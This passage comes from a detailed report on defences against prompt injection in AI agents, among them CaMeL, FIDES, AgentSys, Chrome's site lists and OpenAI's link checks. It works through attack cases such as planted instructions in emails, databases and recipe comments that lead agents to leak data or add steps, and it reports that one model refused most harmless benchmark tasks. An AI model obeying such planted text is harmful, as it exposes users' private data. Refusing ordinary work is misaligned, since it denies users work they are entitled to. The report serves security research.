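| Extract Bob's address | Bob's address, tagged as coming from the notes | A stranger's address, with the same tag |
| Fetch the document | The launch plan, tagged as readable by Bob's team | The same |
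| Check the policy and send | Bob may read it, so the email goes | The stranger may not, so the interpreter stops |

In the tampered case, the attacker has completely manipulated the quarantined model, but the interpreter still blocks the document from being sent because the address isn't on the list of permitted readers. This check doesn't require the interpreter to detect anything odd about the notes.

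The result depends heavily on the policy. If Bob did not yet have access to the launch plan, this policy would block the clean request too. CaMeL can then ask the user to approve the email, which brings back the problem that people approve almost everything. If the tampered notes named a different document that Bob is also allowed to read, the check would pass and Bob would get the wrong document.

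Someone also has to write and update these policies, which the CaMeL paper lists among its limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

A policy that refuses an action late in a long task also wastes the earlier work. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it starts. In one example, a security team requires an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. The researchers' software searches for paths through the program that reach the disconnection without approval, and sends any it finds to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The software can't determine in advance how often a loop will run, so it allows for any number of repetitions and sometimes rejects a safe program.

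### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping an agent's tool calls within a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee holds for any hostile text, including text nobody has thought of yet. This makes it the closest thing agents have to parameterised queries, which largely ended SQL injection. Policies add a guarantee about where data may go, provided the tags and policies are right.

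Neither guarantee ensures that the data is true. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, one of the emails can cause the quarantined model to return an empty or false summary, and the agent will send it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that a stricter policy could refuse to send anything derived from untrusted text, but that policy would also block every accurate summary.

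Untrusted text can also influence which planned actions run. A program may contain a branch, such as "if the email mentions a meeting, create a calendar entry". The sender of the email then decides whether the entry is created, but can't change which actions the program contains.

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted information, so a hostile description like those Invariant Labs demonstrated would reach the planning model directly. CaMeL offers no protection against it.

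The guarantee about data is also weaker in practice than in theory. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when the secret's value causes the program to skip a step, which is an old problem in computer science. Suppose a program changes a public value only when a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the step doesn't run and the interpreter doesn't tag the public value as secret, but anyone who sees that the value is unchanged can work out that the balance is high. The bug that Choi and colleagues found, which let forged data through CaMeL's normal setting, was a simpler case of a lost tag.

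CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formalisation a crucial direction for later work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules have computer-checked proofs. The criticism of CaMeL applies mainly to the tags. The lack of a proof doesn't let an outsider add a new action to a single CaMeL agent's program unless the program itself allows it.

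### AgentDojo

Most measurements of CaMeL come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to measure usefulness and security together. Two of its authors later worked on CaMeL. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, and has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file or booking the cheapest well-rated hotel in London. The original version pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears in something the agent reads during the task, such as an email or a web page.

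After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because text that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many under attack, and the attack success rate.

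The designers wanted other researchers to add new attacks, including ones tailored to each defence, but most studies run the standard ones. That matters a great deal for defences that work by recognising attacks, but little for control-flow integrity, which doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

### Tasks lost, attacks stopped and cost

The revised version of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. The paper's evaluation recorded two successful attacks, and Garby and colleagues explain why neither matters much. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

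CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as without a defence.

Garby and colleagues measured a larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The agents completed 67 and 71 per cent of the tasks with the policies off, but both completed 37.5 per cent with them on. Every attack in the completed runs with policies on failed. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file or a transaction and then move money based on its contents, which a strict policy forbids.

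Few attacks succeeded even with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so the fixed program was enough to block the attack. The exceptions included a task in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out any instruction in the file. This let the attacker choose which tools ran, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

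*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system, gives the lowest task-completion figure for CaMeL on the full benchmark. In its tests, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Developers of a rival have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so this probably understates what it can do. The 50-point estimate comes from the strictest setting that Choi and colleagues tested.

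Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. They gave every agent its own CaMeL in AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent passes parts of a professional task to four specialists. Across five models, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies a drop of about 27 points for the three older models. The researchers had set no policies, so these drops came from planning without seeing the data.

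Part of that loss arises because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for tool output it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format, but with CaMeL someone must describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. Like CaMeL's original designers, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions before it worked reasonably well, and they regard this as a one-time job. A better planner also makes fewer mistakes with such code, which probably explains why the loss shrinks as models improve, although even a better model can't complete tasks that a policy forbids.

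The same study also tested models without CaMeL, on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. Across 949 security cases, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5 per cent succeeded against Fable 5. A company choosing by these numbers would have no reason to adopt CaMeL and lose a tenth or more of its agent's ability.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that reading because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might still succeed. Their warning is justified, since most attempts by one automated attacker failed against Anthropic's Opus 5, but most attempts by a stronger version succeeded. AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak to separate the best models. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted version, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The case for CaMeL now depends on the value of a guarantee, which is high for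 an agent that makes bank transfers and low for one that drafts replies for a person to check.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL works well for a task such as forwarding the three latest emails, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. It works poorly for a request to complete everything on a to-do list, because nobody can write the program before reading the list. About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks have steps that depend on what the agent reads, based on the proportions that Costa and colleagues give for each setting. These include 2 of the 40 office tasks and 7 of the 16 banking tasks.

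Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and every piece of data has a label stating who could have written it and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as well:

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*),

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

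When CaMeL combines two pieces of data, anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

If the planner read a stranger's email, its whole context would become untrusted, and the policies would block consequential actions such as sending a message. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted results with names, as Willison's controller did, and shows the planner everything else. The planner can query a quarantined model about the hidden text and can choose to read the answer.

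This lets it handle some dependent tasks. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and looks only at that answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the meeting details extracted and passes them to the calendar without reading them. A stranger can still cause a false entry, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. FIDES includes the form of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and reject free text from the same source.

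The researchers compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks need. They also excluded from the attack counts cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
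| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows that labels and policies stop the attacks by themselves. Hiding the untrusted text lets the agent keep working afterwards. Travel is the exception because the policies let agents use many travel tools even after reading untrusted text, so hiding it only made those tasks harder. With o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are old, and the results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that newer ones would lose less performance.

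### Isolation without a fixed plan

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, criticise CaMeL and similar systems for giving up flexibility to gain security. In their own design, AgentSys, a main agent starts a separate worker agent for each tool call. The worker reads the tool's output in its own context and returns only the values the main agent asked for, in a form that ordinary software checks. The main agent then decides what to do next, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start.

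The design also limits how long hostile text stays in the agent's context. In an ordinary agent, a planted instruction remains there for every later decision. Wen and colleagues found that in tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when they arrived with the first result and 15.4 per cent when they arrived with the second. AgentSys discards the text along with the worker that read it.

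On AgentDojo, AgentSys allowed 0.78 per cent of attacks and completed 64.36 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 63.54 per cent for an undefended agent. That difference is less than one of the 97 tasks, which suggests that isolation did not measurably reduce task completion. With isolation alone, and no checks on risky actions or suspicious text, AgentSys allowed 2.19 per cent of attacks.

These results are good, but they are measured rates, not a guarantee. The main agent in AgentSys bases its next decision on values from untrusted text, and a value can have the right form and still mislead. AgentSys is therefore closer to a very effective filter than to CaMeL and, like a filter, needs testing against attackers who adapt.

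*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), by contrast, argues in favor of rigidity. It argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees", so developers should ask which narrower agents can do useful work while resisting injection, and deliberately limit what those agents can do. The paper applies its patterns to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants for operating a computer to software engineering agents.

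The disagreement is partly about what limits people will accept on an agent. A bank could build a payments agent that handles twenty kinds of request and refuses the rest, but a personal assistant that refused every unfamiliar request would lose its users to one that didn't.

### Agents that give each other orders

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but companies increasingly use several together. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents working together, each with its own CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator directed both. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

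The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary containing that text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats any request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to send an email to an outside address. The researchers had set no policies that might have blocked the email, but adding the step was enough to break the guarantee of control-flow integrity. Anthropic's auto mode checks delegated tasks for a similar reason.

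The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one input for orders and another for anything that came from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model can't read the second input, and the interpreter blocks any order that contains tool output. Across five models on the adapted AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

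### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that works with a mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen after every click to choose its next action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that screens are predictable enough for a model to plan the actions in advance. The planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran.

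In the headline result, the system kept up to 57 per cent of a large model's performance while using 1.88 times the tokens. The 57 per cent figure comes from 109 desktop tasks attempted with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protected agent completed 62 of them within five attempts each, but only 31, or 28 per cent, on the first. Reaching the higher figure therefore requires a way to pick out the successful attempt.

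Policies are also much harder to write for agents that use a screen. A tool for sending email has a clear purpose and a named recipient, but a click can log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues showed that a disguised advertisement could make the quarantined model misreport the situation, so that the agent followed a harmful branch of its own plan. They tried checking the model's reports against the page's code and against a second model, but attacks got past both checks. The attacker still couldn't add an action to the plan, but the clicks already in it could do a lot of harm.

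### Use outside the laboratory

The CaMeL, FIDES and AgentSys studies report benchmark tests, and none describes a product with customers. This is only weak evidence that no such product exists, because vendors rarely publish how their agents work internally.

The evidence is better for open-source personal agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three popular alternatives, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, even though IronClaw's developers made security a main goal and NemoClaw is designed to run another agent more safely.

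Some working systems use parts of the idea. Saxton's block on actions after an agent reads a web page is a cruder version of the rule in the middle column of the FIDES table. Anthropic's auto mode isolates the classifier that checks actions, but the model that chooses the actions still reads everything.

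## Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may read

CaMeL contains a misled model by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads anything. The agent in Google's Chrome browser has no such plan, because its main model chooses each step after reading the current page. Google instead limits which websites the agent may read and act on during a task. This is a read restriction, a limit on an agent's sources that software outside the model enforces. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, before Google released the agent. Parker accepts that a model exposed to web content is "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions. The limits are meant to keep a hijacked agent away from sites unrelated to the task.

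### The rule that keeps websites apart

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that run when the page opens. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops, for example, a dubious site's scripts from reading a bank's page open in another tab.

An origin is roughly one website. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the exact definition, which uses three parts of a page's address:

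origin = (scheme, host name, port).

A page's origin consists of its scheme, host name and port. The scheme is http or its encrypted form, https. The host name is the site's name, and the port is a number, usually left out of the address, that identifies a service on the site's server. Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page do not. A script may read another page's data only if all three parts match.

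The policy also protects cookies, the stored records that keep a customer logged in. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that the policy holds even if the dubious site embeds the bank's page inside its own in an iframe. The policy doesn't restrict people, though, so a customer can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it anywhere.

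### How an agent gets around the rule

A browsing agent has the same access as its user, who may already be logged in to email, a bank and several shops. It can read pages on one site and type into another, and whatever it reads stays in its context when it moves on. The same-origin policy doesn't block this transfer because no script crosses from one origin to another. If hostile text on a page hijacks the agent, the attacker can reach data that the page's own scripts could not. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

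The researchers tested seven browsers in January and February 2026 and demonstrated a complete attack on one, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The user asked for a summary of a page that had another site's page embedded in it. Planted text led the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which sent it to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents the access this attack needs, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on them. The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to embed its pages and has fairly loose cookie settings. A hostile embedded advertisement can also use the same method to steal from the page around it.

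Data can leak this way without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on the same page. The page contained a frame from another site showing private email, insurance or airline details. In every run, the agent copied data from the frame into the outer page.

### Two lists of sites

Google's design, Agent Origin Sets, gives each session two lists of sites. The agent may read sites on the read-only list, and it may read, click and type on sites on the read-writable list. It can pass data from any listed site only to a read-writable site.

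The effect is easy to count. If a task has *r* read-only sites and *w* read-writable ones, each read-writable site could receive data from every other site on the lists, so

routes for a leak between sites = *w* × (*r* + *w* − 1).

An agent that can read and act on 20 sites has 20 × 19 = 380 routes from a site it reads to a different site it acts on, compared with one route for an agent that can only read one site and act on another.

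A component called the gating function decides which sites go on the lists. The planning model, which chooses the agent's steps, proposes a site, and the gating function checks whether the user's task needs it. A similar check runs when a page tries to send the browser to a new site by itself. Users can share open pages with the agent directly. The planning model may use their content, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add another site.

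The gating function must not receive page content, because a page's author could use it to try to influence the function's decision. Suppose a recipe page claims that the full list of ingredients is in the reader's email. This might lead the planning model to propose opening the inbox, and a gating function that had read the same page might approve. If the function receives only the user's request for a recipe and the name of the proposed site, it has little reason to allow access to the inbox.

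The gating function can still make mistakes, because relevance is a matter of judgement and hostile text can influence which sites the planning model proposes. Once the lists exist, the browser enforces them whatever the planning model outputs, so a hijacked agent cannot access a site that the gating function has refused.

### Leaving out embedded material

A web page often combines material from several origins. A publisher may supply the text of an article while other companies supply the advertisements and the video player, each in its own iframe. The browser assembles the page, so it has a record of where each frame came from. Under Google's design, the browser leaves any frame whose origin is on neither list out of what it passes to the model, though the user still sees that frame.

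Chrome's limits don't require anyone to recognise an attack, unlike the screening that Anthropic uses, though Chrome screens pages for planted instructions as well. The limits also stop attackers from reaching agents through bought advertisements, one of the cheapest ways to reach many agents at once.

Some of the withheld material would have been useful. *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a November discussion at the web standards body W3C, records two objections. One participant would want an agent planning a trip to notice an advertisement for a discounted flight, but not one with a fake virus warning. Another expected users to be frustrated when an agent could not help with something visible on their screen.

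### A recipe and a supermarket

Parker's example of a task that crosses sites is collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user who is logged in to both a supermarket and a bank asks the agent to order the ingredients for a lasagne.

| Site | List | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | Read-only | Read the recipe and the comments below it |
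| Supermarket | Read-writable | Search for products and fill the cart |
| Advertisement embedded in the recipe page | Neither | Nothing, because the browser withholds it |
| Bank | Neither | Nothing |

A hostile comment below the recipe might direct the agent to the bank's site. The planning model may propose going there, but the gating function should block the visit because ordering groceries doesn't require it.

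If the comment asks for the user's home address, the agent can find it in the supermarket account but can't post it on the recipe site, where it may only read. A read-only site receives only the URLs that the agent requests, but these could contain private data, so Chrome separately checks URLs that the model writes.

The comment might instead tell the agent to add an expensive pan to the cart. The lists can't prevent this, because the agent needs permission to fill the cart. Google relies on two other layers for these cases.

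### Checking actions and asking the user

The first is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action before the browser carries it out. It receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content, so hostile text can't reach it directly. Parker says CaMeL and Willison's two-model pattern partly inspired it. When the critic rejects an action, it gives the planning model feedback so that it can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

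The pan is an easy case, since nobody needs to buy one to make lasagne from a list of ingredients. A comment that doubled the amount of cheese would be harder to catch, because the checker has no copy of the recipe to check the quantity against. Anthropic's action classifier has the same weakness for the same reason.

The second layer is the user, whom Chrome consults at three points. It asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Finally, the agent tries to stop before a purchase, a message or another consequential step so that the user can approve it or complete it by hand. If the checker had missed the pan in the lasagne order, the user would therefore still have a chance to remove it before the purchase.

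The agent also keeps a visible log of its steps, and the user can stop it at any time.

### What Google released

The first version was simpler than the design. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable list, but did not explain how this affected reading. The agent may have been able to read only the sites on which it could also act, or its reading may have been unlimited. Either would weaken the protection in the lasagne example. If one list covered both reading and acting, the recipe site would be writable, and a hostile comment could ask the agent to post the user's address there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in tests that Chrome's agent had the access their attack required, which suggests that Chrome was not reliably withholding embedded frames in early 2026.

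In mid-January, *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) said the team was still building its defences against prompt injection. Later that month, Google released the agent as auto browse to American subscribers on its AI Pro and Ultra plans. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, testers had used it to collect tax documents, check whether bills were paid and file expense reports. Such tasks usually involve sites where the user is logged in, and the same-origin policy matters most for those sites. By April, the team was adjusting the defences based on real use and had built more collections of attacks to test them, according to *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026).

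Google has since expanded what its agents can do in Chrome and who can use them. In July, Gemini Spark, another of its agents, became able to work through Chrome. With permission, it can use the user's logged-in accounts and saved Chrome passwords for tasks such as writing to landlords (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). Auto browse reached subscribers in India on desktop and Android (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). On 4 December it became available on the cheaper AI Plus plan in India and the United States (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

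It is less clear how much the site limits have changed. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google article for businesses published in August, says that Chrome confines an agent to sites strictly relevant to its task and that the browsing history now marks pages the agent opened in the background. But neither this article nor Bawa's April update mentions a separate read-only list.

Berschadski also assures employers that an agent cannot reach data its user isn't authorised to see. This limit doesn't protect the data the user is authorised to see, as EchoLeak showed.

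Google tests the agent with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. But neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so their accounts can't be compared with Anthropic's browser results.

### Hostile comments on permitted sites

The lists treat each website as a single source, but many sites mix the owner's text with text from strangers. The supermarket in the example is a read-writable site that holds the user's address and also publishes customers' reviews. An attacker could post a review containing instructions for the agent to publish the address in another review. Agent Origin Sets would allow this because everything happens within one origin. GitHub's Lockdown mode deals with this problem by filtering by author, but Chrome has no general way to tell who wrote each part of a page.

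Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often text on one site can make an agent reveal what it learned on another. In their tests, the user first asked the agent to do a task involving private data on a site such as a bank or pharmacy, then moved to an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms where the researchers had planted instructions. They counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second site.

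ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. In BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the leak rate depended heavily on the second site. It averaged about 20 per cent on the imitation of Reddit and 98 per cent on Google Forms, where an attacker can write the whole page and a request for personal details looks normal. Without the planted text, the agents did not carry data from one site to the other.

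The study did not include Chrome. Agent Origin Sets should prevent this kind of leak when the two sites belong to separate tasks, if the agent also discards what it read on the first. They would not prevent it when one task needs both sites and the agent can write to the second.

SOPGuard, the researchers' remedy, labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label as the agent processes the data. If the agent tries to write data from one origin into another, the browser stops and asks the user for permission. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero, added 2 to 6 per cent to the running time and did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed. But it would also interrupt the lasagne order to ask whether the recipe's ingredients may be sent to the supermarket's site. A user who agreed to such requests out of habit would get no protection.

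A shop can also exploit an agent that stays within its site limits. At the W3C meeting, one participant proposed strict outer limits on the sites an agent can act on, with looser protections inside them. Another objected that a shop inside the limits could still persuade the agent to buy a slightly more expensive product, and that the same pitch could work on everyone who uses that agent. The first participant was less worried by an overpriced sweater than by a shop that could read the user's email. That seems right, and the site limits are meant to prevent the shop from reading the email.

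### Tasks that need many unknown sites

Google suggests using auto browse to get quotes from plumbers. The user can't name the sites in advance, so the gating function has to judge firms it may know little about without seeing their pages. If it is too strict, the agent keeps stopping, but a more lenient function lengthens the lists and increases the number of possible data leaks. Ten plumbers with contact forms mean ten read-writable sites and 10 × 9 = 90 routes for data to leak from one to another. If the agent also reads the user's email to find a description of the plumbing problem, each of the ten sites could receive private messages.

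A separate read-only list is useful for research tasks. An agent that reads 50 unfamiliar sites but can act on none of them has no routes between them, because *w* is zero. If it can also act on all 50, there are 2,450 routes. Even with the list, the agent can still believe false claims it reads, as the hot dog ranking showed.

Parker acknowledges that the right balance is hard to find without watching how people use the agent, and says Google will adjust the gating function to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each such adjustment lets more sites through.

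Even a short list of sites protects the user only if the software applies it correctly. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) report finding a way around the check on permitted sites in Browser Use, a popular open-source agent. Chrome is better placed to apply such a list correctly because it already has to work out origins correctly for every page it displays.

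### Users who approve every request

Chrome's gating function spares users from approving each site, which matters because too many prompts can lead people to grant too much access. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier studies in which this happened. The July paper reviews five commercial agents and 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. It does not cover Chrome or include any tests on users.

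None of the 21 systems reviewed combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement. Most of the commercial agents relied on frequent permission prompts. The main alternative was automatic review by a model, which users could not always control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking.

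Five of the proposed systems use the context, usually including the user's request, to predict what to allow, much as Chrome's gating function does. This saves users effort but gives them less say. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Parker describes how Chrome users can stop a task, but not how they could remove a single site from the lists.

Someone who approves everything in Chrome loses the protection of all three confirmations. The agent can then open the bank's site when the task seems to require it, sign in and complete a purchase. The site lists and the action checker still apply, and the model still doesn't receive the password, so this user is better protected than one who has only a confirmation prompt.

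Asking for approval less often should also help, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as they saw more prompts. But most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fewer prompts won't make approval reliable.

The timing of permission requests may matter as much as their number. One participant at the W3C meeting suggested that users grant access to particular accounts at the start of a task, with the agent logged out of everything else. The agent would not yet have read any web pages, so none could have influenced what it asks for. The user would have to know which accounts the task needs, which is easy for a grocery order but harder for a tax return.

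Google is now considering a permission system for other companies' agents that operate Chrome. Many of these agents use a tool built for software testing, which gives them almost unlimited control of the browser. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reported in November that Google's engineers had proposed restricted sessions, in which an agent must request access to particular sites and commands. The browser could show which tabs an agent was using and let the user withdraw permission at any time. The proposal is at an early stage and does not yet prevent an agent that has permission to click on a page from clicking the button that deletes the user's data as well as the one that opens a menu. Foerster and colleagues encountered the same problem.

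## Stored pages, link checks and allowed-site lists in ChatGPT and coding agents

Chrome limits its agent to certain sites for each task. OpenAI also restricts what its agents fetch, but mostly by controlling which exact address they open or which copy of a page they read. ChatGPT checks whether an address is already public before opening it automatically. Some organisations can confine ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses stored copies by default. An optional setting called Lockdown Mode switches off many of ChatGPT's external connections. All of these restrictions do more to prevent leaks of private data than to stop agents from reading hostile text.

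### How reading a page can leak data

When an agent opens a page, it sends the full web address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain private data, as the image address in EchoLeak did. In *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), OpenAI notes that sites commonly log these requests, and that the user may notice nothing if the agent loads an image or previews a link in the background.

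An agent that can only read web pages can still send data out. An ordinary browsing tool supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Search queries also send text out, and OpenAI tells organisations that stored pages can reduce the number of queries that reach outside search companies.

### The comparison with social engineering

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI explained why it concentrates on consequences. Early planted instructions were blunt orders, which newer models are less likely to follow. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person with a plausible story. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email claimed that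 the reader's assistant had full authority to send an employee's name and address to an outside system.

OpenAI reports that this attack worked 50 per cent of the time in testing. The user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to check every source that might have information about the new employee process. This request helped the attacker because it matched the email's subject and directed the agent to follow up whatever it found. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts or name the model. The figure is best read as the success rate of one good attack paired with one user request that helped it, and it can't be compared with the contest and benchmark results for current models.

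OpenAI says that filters for incoming text usually miss a fully developed attack like this email, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter would need context such as whether the company really had such a system and whether the user had agreed to use it.

Businesses face the same difficulty with human staff. A customer service worker who can grant refunds will meet customers who lie about a missing payment or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so it also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI wants similar limits on agents, so that a successful deception does little damage.

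David C of the NCSC reached much the same conclusion from the way language models process text. OpenAI's argument for limiting damage doesn't depend on this, because even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could be fooled by a convincing lie. The argument would therefore still hold if models improved greatly. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one is not always feasible or worth the cost.

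The comparison fits money better than information. A cap on refunds keeps a loss small, but one password may be all an attacker needs. OpenAI says that systems built on this principle are effective against both kinds of manipulation, but gives no figures.

To decide where to put the limits, OpenAI looks for a "source", a way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability, such as following a link, that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. An attacker needs both, and most of the measures in ChatGPT apply to the sink.

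### Checking whether an address is already public

OpenAI gives two reasons why letting an agent open only well-known sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site may lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, because people use far more than the most popular sites, and users would learn to click through them.

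OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A crawler, which is a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If *u* is the full address an agent wants to open and *I* is the crawler's index, then

the agent may open *u* automatically only if *u* ∈ *I*.

Suppose a hostile email instructs the agent to open a stranger's web page with the user's home address added to the end of the link. The page itself may well be in the index, but the link with the address added should not be, because it was created in this conversation. The check therefore fails, and the system either directs the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

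The link check limits the data an agent sends out, but it does almost nothing to block harmful content in the pages the agent reads. A public page full of planted instructions passes as easily as an encyclopedia article, and OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. Even for outgoing data, OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's secrets.

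This protection, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also covers navigation in the Atlas browser and both searches and navigation in Deep Research. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows about fail earlier, when the model refuses, so Safe Url is rarely needed. That is encouraging, but it leaves out any theft that nobody noticed.

The check is inconvenient when a legitimate address is not yet public or never will be. A document that a colleague shared through a private link will probably fail, as will a page published a few minutes ago or a hotel search with the user's dates in the address. The user may then be asked to decide, and may approve the link out of habit. OpenAI's warning at least displays the link, which gives a careful user more information than Claude in Chrome's request to click something unspecified.

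### Reading stored copies

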